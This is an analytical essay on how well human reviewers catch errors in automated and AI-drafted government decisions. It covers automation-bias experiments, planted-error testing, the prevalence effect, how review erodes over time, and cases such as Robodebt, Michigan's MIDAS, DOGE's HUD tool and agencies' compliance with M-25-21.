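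Ruschemeier and the psychologist Lukas Hondrich took this further in a 2024 article on automation bias in public administration. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises their argument as a criticism of the legal distinction between fully automated and human decisions. A decision can formally count as human even when the official relied far too heavily on the software. Their legal and psychological argument gives a reason to expect errors from busy caseworkers but does not measure how many they make.

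Spatola, a social psychologist, ran experiments on how reliance builds up and reports that people came to depend more on systems that gave direct answers than on those that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were worse at noticing even obvious errors.

If his results hold for officials, testing reviewers during their first week with new software could overstate how well they catch errors. The benefits office would need to test them again after six months, when they have seen the software be right a thousand times.

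### Checking text from language models

There is very little evidence on how well officials check a language model's draft. The closest experiments come from medicine and business.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with help from ChatGPT. All had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers put deliberate errors into ChatGPT's advice on three of the cases. Doctors given sound advice scored about 85%, and those given the altered advice about 73%. The experiment was small, but its design suits the question unusually well because the researchers knew exactly where the errors were and the doctors could have caught them using the case notes.

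A much larger experiment involved 758 management consultants. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave some of them a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. Spreadsheet figures suggested one answer, but the interview notes pointed to another. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI got it right, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used it. Consultants trained to use the model did worse than those who used it without training.

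Officials could make the same kind of mistake with the dam-siren rule if they started from a fluent draft about text alerts and never opened the campsite owner's letter.

Both experiments used outdated models. Current models probably make fewer such mistakes, but that doesn't mean reviewers would catch a larger share of the rest. The participants were also using the model to do a task themselves. An official whose only job is to check a draft might be more suspicious of it, or might be less involved and notice less.

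### Officials at work

Field studies show what officials do under normal conditions, but researchers often can't tell which outputs were wrong. Police trials of live facial recognition in London are a partial exception, because an officer who stops somebody can check their identity. Green cites Fussey and Murray, who observed the trials and found that officers judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as they were.

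Fussey and Murray counted 42 matches. Officers in the control room dismissed 16 and thought the other 26 credible enough to act on. Four of those 26 people were lost in the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. The match was wrong for 14 of those stopped and correct for eight.

The officers filtered out some of the matches, and if the 16 they dismissed were all false, they spared 16 people an unnecessary stop. But most of the stops they made were mistakes. They had to compare faces quickly from imperfect images, and the system had already flagged the faces as a match.

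Child welfare staff in Allegheny County did better at catching errors. They consult a risk score when someone phones to report possible neglect or abuse, and for a time a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later worked out the correct scores, so they could see how the staff had handled the wrong ones.

The staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and the county's records, and could see when a score made no sense given that information. This is some of the best evidence that ordinary officials can catch software errors, although a technical fault may produce odder scores than a model's everyday mistakes do.

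### One override in a hundred

Critics of human review often quote a figure from Poland's job centres. From 2014, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, software there sorted unemployed people into three groups, using 24 pieces of information about each person from registration and an interview. The group determined what help a person could apply for. The third group, about 30% of the unemployed, was for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

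The government intended the software to advise clerks, who could accept or reject its results. Early statistics showed that clerks overrode just under 1% of results. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider cases in detail, but they also feared trouble from their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision.

The clerks may have hardly reviewed anything. In support of this, *Human in the loop*, an Austrian Academy of Sciences notice for a seminar by the researcher Karolina Sztandar-Sztanderska, says she has evidence that frontline staff relied on the software too much. But her paper *How Context Matters* (2025) attributes the quality of their oversight to policy, the organisation, professional factors and the technology, as well as psychology.

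Practice also varied widely between job centres. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer in effect made the decision in many areas, but in others its output was only one part of a broader assessment. Some decisions may have been adjusted to meet the unemployed person's expectations.

An adjustment of that kind could easily go uncounted in the override rate. During the interview, a clerk had to match the person's answer about their main obstacle to work with one of 22 options. If she wanted to place someone in the second group, which received the most help, she could perhaps choose a different option before the software calculated the group. The software would then assign the person to the second group, and the case would count as one where she agreed with the software.

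There were other signs that the software was often wrong. Poland's Supreme Audit Office found it ineffective and capable of discrimination, and 44% of local job centres called it useless in their daily work. The government decided to scrap it by December 2019. Since so many job centres thought the software was useless, staff are unlikely to have agreed with the 99% of results they left unchanged.

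### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

An override rate of 1% is almost impossible to interpret without evidence of how many mistakes the software made. Suppose two benefits offices each review 1,000 draft refusals and change ten. If caseworkers in Office A found all ten of the software's mistakes, while those in Office B found only ten of 100, both offices could still truthfully report the same override rate to a legislator.

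In general:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs that reviewers change) + (share of outputs that are right × share of right outputs that reviewers change)

The agency normally knows only the rate on the left. A low rate could mean that the software is accurate and reviewers are attentive, or that the software is poor and reviewers approve its outputs without checking them.

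A high override rate is also ambiguous. A manager who wants to show that her caseworkers don't automatically approve the software's drafts could tell them to change one refusal in twenty. If the software was right about most of those claimants, the changes would make the decisions worse. Green's sources suggest that when American judges override risk scores, they often do so to detain people the tool would have released.

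The agency needs to know how many errors its reviewers miss. It can measure this by planting errors in the queue. Someone outside the review team prepares, say, 50 refusals that are definitely wrong, mixes them with the real ones over several months, and counts how many of the 50 the caseworkers stop.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Draft refusals reviewed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals from the software | 10 | 100 |
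| Wrong refusals that caseworkers stopped | 10 | 10 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Planted errors stopped, out of 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Wrong refusals sent to claimants | 0 | 90 |

Office B can now also estimate how many errors its software makes. Its caseworkers stopped a tenth of the planted errors, so the ten real errors they stopped were probably about a tenth of the total, which would be about 100.

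Airports already test their security screeners by using software to add images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn afterwards that the weapon was not real. A benefits office could test caseworkers in a similar way, using complete files for invented claimants. It could automatically block letters to these claimants in case a caseworker approves one.

The planted errors have to resemble real ones. If every invented claimant lives on the same street, caseworkers will soon learn to recognise them. The office also has to count how many correct refusals its caseworkers reject, because a caseworker who rejected every decision would catch all the planted errors.

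Small tests give imprecise estimates of how many errors reviewers catch. If caseworkers stop 25 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could reasonably be from 36% to 64%. The flood agency would find it harder to get a precise estimate because it publishes only one page a week. If it planted one jammed-gauge error a month and the analyst found nine of the twelve, her true rate could be as low as 43% or as high as 95%. The agency might do better to give several analysts a set of old drafts, although they would know they were being tested and would probably try harder.

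A second caseworker could instead recheck a random sample of real refusals without seeing the first caseworker's decision. This would reveal kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant, but it is much slower. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, the office would have to recheck about 1,000 to find 50 errors, which would take nearly 670 hours at 40 minutes each.

### The prevalence effect

Even a conscientious reviewer may miss more errors as they become rarer. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this in 2005, in a short paper in *Nature* called *Rare items often missed in visual searches*. Volunteers looked at cluttered images, a bit like X-rays of luggage, and said whether each contained a tool. The researchers varied how often a tool was there:

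| Images that contained a tool | Tools that volunteers missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Volunteers searching images for tools gave up sooner when tools were rare. After dozens of images with no tool, people expect the next one to have none either, and they stop looking before they have searched it properly. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) concluded from later experiments that people had begun to require more evidence before reporting a target, not that they had become worse at seeing it.

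This was a visual task in a laboratory, and some of the misses may have been slips. When Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, most of the effect disappeared in their version of the task. But experts show a similar pattern at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

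For the effect to apply to documents, the reviewer would have to be searching for errors, have a sense from experience of how rare they are, and be free to decide when to stop looking. This probably describes a caseworker with a queue of refusals. But the error would also have to be visible on the page, as the tool was in the image. A jammed gauge comes fairly close, because the analyst can see a flat line on a chart. A refusal that gives the wrong income looks like one that gives the right income, so the caseworker will find the mistake only if she opens the claimant's file. She might well be less inclined to open it if errors are rare, but the 2005 experiment didn't test that.

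The percentages can't be assumed to hold in an office, but they show that better software would usually still be worth having. Suppose the share of wrong refusals falls from 10% to 1%, and caseworkers miss errors at the rates in the table. Out of 1,000 refusals, the number of wrong ones that reach claimants falls from 16 to three, even though caseworkers miss nearly twice the proportion of errors. Caseworkers also catch far fewer errors per hour of review, which gives managers a reason to cut review time.

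### Conditions under which review has worked

The best-supported way to help reviewers catch errors is to give them information that doesn't come from the software. The staff in Allegheny County could compare a score with what the caller had told them, and the flood analyst can phone the county. Forming a view before seeing the software's also seems to help. Agudo and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge defendants with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Wrong advice reduced the volunteers' accuracy more when they received it before making their own judgment than when they received it afterwards.

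The benefits office could therefore show its caseworkers the claimant's file before the draft refusal. This would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save, so the office might do it only for a sample of cases, or for refusals that would leave someone unable to pay their rent.

An explanation from the software is a poor substitute for independent information. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce overreliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation is easier than doing the task unaided and people have an incentive to scrutinise the output. Linking a draft refusal to the payslip it relies on would probably meet the first condition, unlike a three-paragraph account of how the model weighs income.

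Time matters partly because reviewers need it to look things up, and the Polish clerks mostly blamed a lack of it. Slowing people down can help by itself. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations when they had to wait for the advice, ask for it or make their own choice first. Participants gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings, so an agency that chooses review software by staff preference may pick a less effective design. None of these studies establishes how many minutes a reviewer needs to check a refusal of benefits.

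Feedback helped in the search experiments. Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways of keeping volunteers alert to rare targets, and most failed. But after a short burst of practice with many targets and feedback on every answer, volunteers kept up a better standard when targets became rare again. Caseworkers seldom get such feedback, because a claimant who wrongly loses her benefits may never appeal. An office can provide it by planting errors and telling caseworkers which ones they missed.

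Reviewers also need the power to reject an output and the ability to use it without harming themselves. The evidence for this is observational and can't isolate the effect. Formally, clerks in Poland could refuse a result more easily than staff in Allegheny County, who needed a supervisor's approval for some overrides. But the Polish clerks worried about the consequences if someone later questioned an override, whereas a clerk who accepted a wrong result could blame the computer. An agency could reduce this difference in exposure to blame by asking reviewers to give reasons for a sample of their approvals as well as for their overrides.

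## How review is reduced over time

Reviewers catch more errors when they have time to open the file or phone the county, and that time is easy to cut. Agencies more often weaken review gradually than announce that they have stopped checking. They keep the reviewer but give her more items, or less to do with each one, until she no longer catches many errors. This can take years, and each step may look sensible at the time.

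### The same 100 hours

Suppose the flood agency starts publishing short notices about single stretches of river, and its software drafts 1,000 a month. An analyst checks ten an hour, so reviewing them all takes her 100 hours. Of the drafts, 50 (5%) are wrong, and she catches 80% of those, so ten wrong notices reach the public.

Two years later the software drafts a notice for nearly every stretch of river every day, or about 40,000 a month. It has also improved, and only 0.5% of its drafts are wrong. The agency still has one analyst with 100 hours, so she checks one notice in forty. Her 1,000 notices contain about five errors, and she now catches only half of them. (The 50% is an assumption, but a fall of some kind would fit the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss more errors as they become rarer.)

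| | At the start | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Notices a month | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Wrong drafts | 50 | 200 |
| Hours of review | 100 | 100 |
| Notices checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors caught | 40 | 2.5 |
| Wrong notices published | 10 | 197.5 |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.4 | 0.025 |

The last row is the error yield:

error yield = items checked per hour × share of items that are wrong × share of wrong items that the reviewer catches

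The yield has fallen to a sixteenth of what it was. Most of the fall reflects an improvement, because errors are ten times rarer, but the analyst also misses a larger share of them.

The yield is a poor guide to how much review the agency needs because the formula leaves out the number of notices published. The analyst's manager can see from the log that she used to find an error every two and a half hours and now finds one every 40 hours, so she looks like a waste of money. But the agency is publishing almost twenty times as many wrong notices as before, and nobody knows unless someone rechecks notices after publication.

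Partly because of the software, the share of published notices that are wrong has fallen from about 1% to about 0.5%, so residents can trust any single notice more than before. The agency now publishes so many more notices that it does more harm in total, but it may well do more good too, since many stretches of river previously had no notices.

Checking every output would take 4,000 hours a month, or 40 analysts spending 100 hours each. The Agriculture Department official who called keeping a person in the loop "untenable" blamed staff cuts, but a growing workload can cause the same shortage of reviewers in an agency that has made no cuts.

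### From every notice to the doubtful ones

The agency would probably move in stages from checking every notice to checking one in forty. When the software reaches 3,000 notices a month, the analyst falls behind, and her manager tells her to check a random third. The other 2,000 now go out without human review, but the agency can still estimate from the sample how often the software is wrong.

As volume grows and the sample turns up fewer errors, the manager looks for a better use of the analyst's time. The software gives each draft a confidence score, so he asks her to review only drafts that score below 90%. This is efficient if low-scoring drafts are wrong more often than the others, but it only catches errors that lower the score. A jammed gauge sends steady readings, and the software may give a rating based on them a score of 99%. The analyst would have noticed the flat line on the chart,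 but she no longer reviews drafts that score that high.

The agency has also stopped learning about the notices it doesn't check. If a vendor's update doubles the errors among high-scoring drafts, the analyst won't see the change because those drafts don't enter the review queue.

The agency can then lower the threshold to fit the time available for review. For example, if 1,500 drafts a month score below 90% but the analyst can check only 1,000, the software's administrator might lower the threshold to 85% so that the queue fits the analyst's hours. Drafts scoring between 85% and 90% would skip review, although nobody has shown that they are safe to publish.

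### When review becomes proofreading

A review can shrink while keeping the same name. The analyst's original task was to compare each rating with the gauge readings. After a mayor complains about a misspelt village, someone adds place names to the list of things to check. Then the agency halves the time for each notice. She can check a spelling in a few seconds, but checking a gauge may take a phone call, so she ends up checking only the spelling.

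Override rates may not show that a reviewer is checking less. If she corrects a comma or a village name in every tenth notice, her override rate is 10%, and a legislator who sees that may think she is checking the software's output closely. An agency that wants a useful override rate needs to count changes to a rating separately from corrections like these.

When a US agency uses a model to draft a regulation, proofreading the draft may also not satisfy the agency's duty to reason for itself. Ascher thinks meeting that duty could take as much human judgment as an ordinary rulemaking. If he is right, the agency can't get most of the promised time savings without skipping checks it owes the public.

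When experts leave, review is more likely to shrink to proofreading, because the people who leave are often the ones who could have recognized a confident but wrong answer. For example, an agency that now sees review as checking text might replace a retiring analyst who has worked on rivers for twenty years with a good editor. At a panel in July 2025, covered by Newhouse (2025), one speaker described "more of an exodus" than an inflow of people into the US government. Another worried that staff would rely on an AI tool's answer because it seemed confident. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* describes an administration that is cutting the workforce while pursuing ambitious regulatory goals, and has turned to AI to do "more" with less.

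Those who stay can lose skill too. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people who only monitor a process get little practice at running it, although they must take over when something unusual happens. Some recent evidence comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies in four Polish centres before and after doctors there began using AI to spot growths. In examinations without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28% to 22%. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and nobody seems to have done a similar study of caseworkers. Still, the flood agency should worry that an analyst who has not rated a river by herself for three years may have lost skill.

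### Temporary exceptions, batches and deadlines

During a storm, the agency has a good reason to skip review: a late notice would do more harm than an unchecked one, in its manager's judgment. He sets a timer that releases each draft after ten minutes. The rain has stopped by the following Monday, but the analyst has a week's backlog, so he decides to leave the timer on until she catches up. Nobody has complained by the end of the month. When the next budget is set, her hours have gone to another project, and the manager would have to ask for them back in order to turn the timer off.

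Software can also make approval quicker than reading. If the queue has a "select all" button, a manager can approve 200 notices with one click. The log will show 200 approvals, perhaps all at the same time. Something similar happened with the US humanities grants that DOGE cancelled. Tech Policy Press quotes the court's finding that DOGE adopted reasons generated by ChatGPT "to justify terminating grant after grant".

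Deadlines can also reduce the time available for review. An agency that used to take a day to write a notice may set a one-day target. Once software drafts the notice in a second, managers tend to base a new target on the software's speed, although the reviewer reads no faster than before. Deadlines for human work can also shorten for political reasons. In The Regulatory Review's *DOGE Is Dead, But Deregulation Is Just Getting Started* (2025), a former head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews regulations, criticises a memo that sets "dramatically shorter timelines" for reviewing repeals. She thinks the memo puts speed ahead of durability and could lead to worse regulations.

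### Why nobody has to decide to stop

If a wrong notice leads to an inquiry, a legislator may ask who decided to stop checking the river notices. The manager began checking only a sample to clear a backlog, the administrator adjusted a threshold, the personnel office filled a vacancy with the best applicant, and the finance office moved some hours that nobody seemed to be using. All of them can truthfully say they never decided to end review, and most would probably have refused if asked to.

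This can happen because the check was a norm, so the manager needs nobody's permission to cut checks to a third of the notices and doesn't have to record the change. If a statute had required an analyst to check every notice, he would have broken the law the first time he had only a sample checked, although agencies can avoid some written requirements by reclassifying the software or granting a waiver.

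Review is also easier to cut than to restore. The manager can halve it in an afternoon, but to restore it he needs money and trained staff, and he has to justify spending 40 hours to find one error.

Staff also tend to treat the absence of disaster as evidence that a smaller check is enough. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the rocket seals on earlier flights, but they gradually came to accept the damage because those shuttles returned safely. A flood agency gets even weaker warnings, because the river doesn't rise most weeks and most wrong ratings therefore do no visible harm. An analyst who joins after the third cut learns the reduced check as normal.

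### Robodebt

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government demanded that people repay welfare benefits they had supposedly received in error. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*.

The welfare department had compared benefit records with tax records for years, treating a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Officers manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They read each file and made enquiries, with the employer if necessary.

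According to Services Australia, the department ran a pilot called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process" in early 2015. Staff still handled the cases, but the department increasingly left it to recipients to explain the mismatch. If they didn't, it could spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculate a debt from the result.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year. Averaged over 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have failed to report A$13,000 of income to the welfare office. An officer could have learned the dates of the job from a five-minute call to her employer.

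In September 2016 the department moved the process online. The website asked people to confirm or correct their income, sometimes from years earlier. If they didn't respond, the system could average their income and raise a debt without an officer examining the case. News reports at the time said the department was sending 20,000 letters a week, as many as the number of cases officers had previously reviewed in a year. Spending two hours reviewing each one would have taken about 1,000 full-time officers.

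The Senate committee report *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,000 each. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did" (quoted in IDM, *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*). It described the software as "extremely rigid", a set of business rules that could not go beyond the actions its designers had specified (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The Commissioner also found it remarkable how little interest officials had shown in whether the scheme was legal and "how rushed its implementation was", according to an overview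 by the financial regulator APRA (2024).

The legal problem limits what can be concluded from Robodebt about human review. Benefit law generally required the department to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight, which an average doesn't show. An officer who followed an instruction to average the student's income would have reached the same wrong debt as the software. The old review protected people because officers looked for evidence, and the department had begun to give up looking for it before it removed the officers.

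An outside check also failed when the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated in 2017. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people referred by the Royal Commission (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026). According to Canberra Daily, it found that a former deputy secretary had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. An auditor who relies on an agency's own account of its checks may not learn that the checks have been removed.

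### MIDAS

Michigan removed its reviewers much more abruptly. Its unemployment insurance agency switched on MIDAS in October 2013, and for almost two years the software could find people guilty of fraud without any employee looking at the case.

The software looked for differences between what claimants and employers had reported, according to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a lawsuit by people the system had accused. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits, so a person accused of wrongly receiving $3,000 could owe a $12,000 penalty on top of repaying the $3,000.

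The agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and overturned nearly 21,000, which is the source of the 93% error rate.

Review of the river notices ended because errors became rare, but that cannot explain what happened in Michigan. If someone had checked ten randomly chosen automatic findings in the first month, about nine would have proved wrong. At half an hour each, the checks would have taken five hours and found almost two errors an hour, nearly five times the rate in the analyst's first, busy month. Review would have been well worth the time, but the agency couldn't learn this because its log was empty.

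### The Transportation Department's plan

The US Transportation Department openly proposed to reduce review as part of its plan to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026, based on department records and interviews with six staff members.

At a demonstration in December 2025, the presenter reportedly told more than 100 employees that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He asked the audience for a topic, typed in some keywords and got a document that looked like a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would go into the federal regulations. The presenter showed little concern about invented facts, because staff could correct them. An employee concluded that their jobs would be "to proofread this machine product".

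According to notes from a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, thought that getting a draft out of Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for OIRA, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, and added that the department was "flooding the zone".

Thirty days may be enough time. If Gemini really takes 20 minutes to draft a rule, people have almost the whole month to check it. Three lawyers working for 20 days would have 60 lawyer-days, which might be plenty for one simple amendment. If they had ten rules to check, they would have six lawyer-days for each, and if they had sixty, they would have one. A department that wants to issue many rules quickly is likely to have closer to sixty than one, and this department also has fewer people to check them. ProPublica found that it had a net loss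 of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump's return to office, including more than 100 attorneys.

The plan combines several of the pressures on the river notices: more drafts, fewer experts, a deadline based on the software's speed, and a reviewer who becomes a proofreader. At an AI summit that January, another of the department's officials said that many people see humans as a "choke point". He predicted that humans would eventually fall back to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

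It is less clear how far the department has gone. A staff member told ProPublica that it had used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. But two senior administration technology officials doubted its claim to be leading a wider federal effort, and one called it "very much a marketing thing". The evidence about proofreading comes from employees' recollections of a sales pitch, so it shows only what the presenter seemed to want. The department may still review its drafts more carefully than he suggested.

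### DOGE's 12 minutes for 100,000 comments

DOGE's slides and reviewer guide for the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which became public as *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), compare the time lawyers spend on each section of a regulation with and without the tool. They put the time for analysing and answering more than 100,000 public comments at ten hours without the tool and 12 minutes with it.

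Twelve minutes divided among 100,000 comments is 0.0072 seconds each, which Ascher and Lewis round up to 0.01. The slide counts hours per section, so a regulation with ten sections might get ten times as long, but that would still be less than a tenth of a second per comment. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a lawyer could read 3,000 words in 12 minutes, or about five letters from people like the campsite owner.

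Under DOGE's plan, the tool would sort the comments by argument, and lawyers would choose which arguments belonged in the final rule. The lawyers were not expected to read the comments themselves. This is more defensible when most comments are copies. If 95,000 of 100,000 comments came from ten form letters, staff would have only about 5,000 different texts to consider, though reading them at two minutes each would still take about 167 hours.

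The estimate of current practice, ten hours for 100,000 comments, is also odd because it allows only about a third of a second per comment. In FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, a former Labor Department employee called DOGE's assumptions "wildly incorrect" because review often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted quickly. An agency that relies on such a low estimate will underestimate how much human work it is removing.

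The guide also made agreement easier than disagreement. It treated the tool's proposed deletions as "the default case". A reviewer could accept a deletion by selecting "agree", but to keep the section she had to write three or four sentences explaining why it was essential. If each explanation took ten minutes, a reviewer with 100 sections to finish in an eight-hour day could keep at most 48, even if she spent no time reading.

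*DOGE Builds AI Tool* (JL, 2025), a repost of a Washington Post report, describes DOGE's claim that the tool had completed decisions on 1,083 sections of HUD regulations in under two weeks. One HUD employee said it had sometimes misread the law and wrongly concluded that a regulation went beyond the statute. The same report describes White House staff tracking how fast agencies cut regulations. An agency official complained that the White House wanted the agency "higher on the leader board" when the agency lacked the staff to write the notices.

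DOGE's slides also promised that agency teams would "make all the decisions", and the guide had columns in which policy and legal reviewers marked their work complete, so a person would formally have approved every deletion. HUD told the Post that it had not completed any decisions on using AI to cut regulations, and FedScoop could not establish whether the tool had affected any HUD rule. Ascher and Lewis note that the many repeals expected had not happened. But some agencies already use AI to analyse comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention does so with a generative AI tool.

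### Where agencies restored review

Reductions in human review can be reversed. Michigan brought people back into the process of making fraud findings. In Australia, the department changed Robodebt several times after the online launch, and BTW Media notes that later versions involved staff more. In November 2019, the government stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone.

Both restorations of human review came only after many people had received automated accusations, and outsiders did much to bring them about. Claimants sued, journalists collected their stories, and in Australia a test case ended with the government conceding that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. Claimants could do this because each had a letter demanding money, unlike people who read an incorrect river notice or a commenter whose argument was lost when it was sorted into the wrong group.

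Michigan's 44% error rate for cases with human involvement suggests that restoring the old number of staff won't help much if they have lost the habit of looking for evidence, or if the agency still measures them by how quickly they clear the queue. According to Services Australia, the Australian government accepted the Royal Commission's recommendations in full or in principle. They include considering a consistent legal framework for automated government services and giving people a clear way to seek review of automated decisions.

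### When less review is justified

The flood agency might still be right to check fewer notices. It catches 0.025 errors an hour, or one every 40 hours, so each one costs $2,400 to catch if an hour of checking costs $60. That is worth paying to catch an error that would have left a family in a house about to flood, but not to correct a misspelt village name. The agency could reasonably stop checking place names by hand and keep checking ratings.

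The agency should first find out how accurate the software is. An expert could rate 3,000 notices from the gauge readings without seeing the software's ratings, and then compare the two. If she found no errors, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 0.1%. At ten notices an hour, the test would take 300 hours, or three months of the analyst's reviewing time. An error rate of 0.1% would still mean 40 wrong notices a month out of 40,000. The agency can use the test to estimate how many errors to expect, but someone still has to decide whether that many is acceptable, and ideally put their reasons in writing.

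The test notices also need to resemble the ones the agency will publish. If all 3,000 come from a dry summer, the agency will learn little about how well the software works during a flood.

The agency could also make better use of its 100 hours by concentrating more of them on the most doubtful notices. Suppose the 500 most doubtful notices contain 50 of the month's 200 errors. The analyst could spend 50 hours on those and 50 on a random 500 of the rest. If she still catches half the errors she sees, she would stop about 26 a month, ten times as many as before. Only about one of those would come from the random sample, but checking it would help the agency notice when the software starts making errors with high confidence.

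Finally, the agency could decide in advance when to resume full review. It might go back to checking every rating for a river if the random sample contained more than a set number of errors. It might also do so if the vendor replaced the model, because tests of the old model would be little evidence of the new one's accuracy. The manager would also have to reserve reviewers' hours for this, or limit the number of notices until the new model had passed its test. If he had already assigned those hours to other work, the agency would learn that its software had got worse but have nobody to check the notices.

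## Whether written rules hold better than norms

The manager at the flood agency could cut the checks on river notices because no rule required them. But if there had been a rule, he might just have looked for a way round it, perhaps by deciding that a two-line update was not a "notice". Rules can therefore fail too, though perhaps less often than norms, or in ways that outsiders can spot more easily.

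The evidence on whether written rules hold better than norms consists of individual cases. A good test would take similar agencies using similar software, give half of them a binding rule and the other half only guidance, and recheck a sample of their outputs three years later. None of the cases below comes from such a comparison. They involve very different kinds of work, so an agency that did well under a rule might have done just as well under a norm because it had more money or better managers. Most of the evidence also concerns what agencies wrote down about their safeguards, which is a poor guide to how carefully anyone read an output.

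### The April 2026 deadline

M-25-21 gave US federal agencies a year to apply its minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. The year ended on 3 April 2026. For FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, reporters asked 28 agencies how they had complied and looked at the updated inventories that some had published. Six of the agencies show how much the results varied:

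| Agency | What it told FedScoop | What its inventory showed |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | It had complied | All nine compliance fields filled in for 90 deployed high-impact uses; four others moved back to pre-deployment or retired |
| Labor | It had complied, and had paused or stopped any use that fell short | One high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| NASA | It had removed uses that fell short, and its one high-impact use had proper guardrails | Monitoring plans for that use still in progress; no completed independent review |
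| State | It had decommissioned nothing | One high-impact use retired; no information on appeals for the other two |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | It was still confirming the status of its uses | A records system relabelled as not high-impact; one deployed use that did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | No reply | Both deployed high-impact uses relabelled as not high-impact |

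At least five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither replied nor updated their inventories.

Veterans Affairs offers the best evidence that the deadline worked. Its high-impact uses include software that helps review colonoscopies and breast exams, and the department had to state what it had done about each one. It may have withdrawn the other four because they would have missed the deadline, or for other reasons. The completed fields give an auditor 90 sets of claims to check, though they don't prove that the safeguards work.

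The Energy Department's two relabelled uses were Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The new label may well be correct, since a scientist who asks Copilot to tidy an email is not basing a consequential decision on its output. But staff can use a general-purpose assistant for almost anything. If a manager there asked Copilot to rank job applicants, the label would be wrong for that use, and the department might never find out.

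Few agencies used waivers, and most didn't mention them in their inventories. In the one example FedScoop describes, the Energy Department's chief AI officer waived the independent review of a tool used at Los Alamos National Laboratory to search documents for lessons learned. The department had classed the tool as not high-impact, so it probably didn't need a waiver.

Waivers might be rare because agencies are complying. But waivers also take more work than relabelling, because the chief AI officer must recertify each one every year, so an agency that wanted to avoid the safeguards would probably relabel the use instead. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that waivers were "worth paying attention to" as a sign of how well agencies were managing their risks.

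Agencies that missed the deadline did not necessarily stop using the tool. Immigration agents, for example, use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and compare their faces with agency records. In January 2026 Homeland Security listed it as high-impact and in use since May 2025. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had not completed an impact assessment or monitoring plan for the app and had no fail-safe or appeal process for it. FedScoop described the app as still in use after the deadline. Either the department had finished the missing work without publishing it, or agents were using a tool that M-25-21 required them to stop using.

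### When a claim of review removes the duty to prove it

Homeland Security's January inventory listed 205 active uses. The department classed 51 as high-impact and 108 as not high-impact. It classed the other 46, almost as many as it kept in the high-impact category, as "presumed high-impact but determined not". These appeared to fall under M-25-21's list of uses presumed to be high-impact, but an official decided that they didn't meet the definition.

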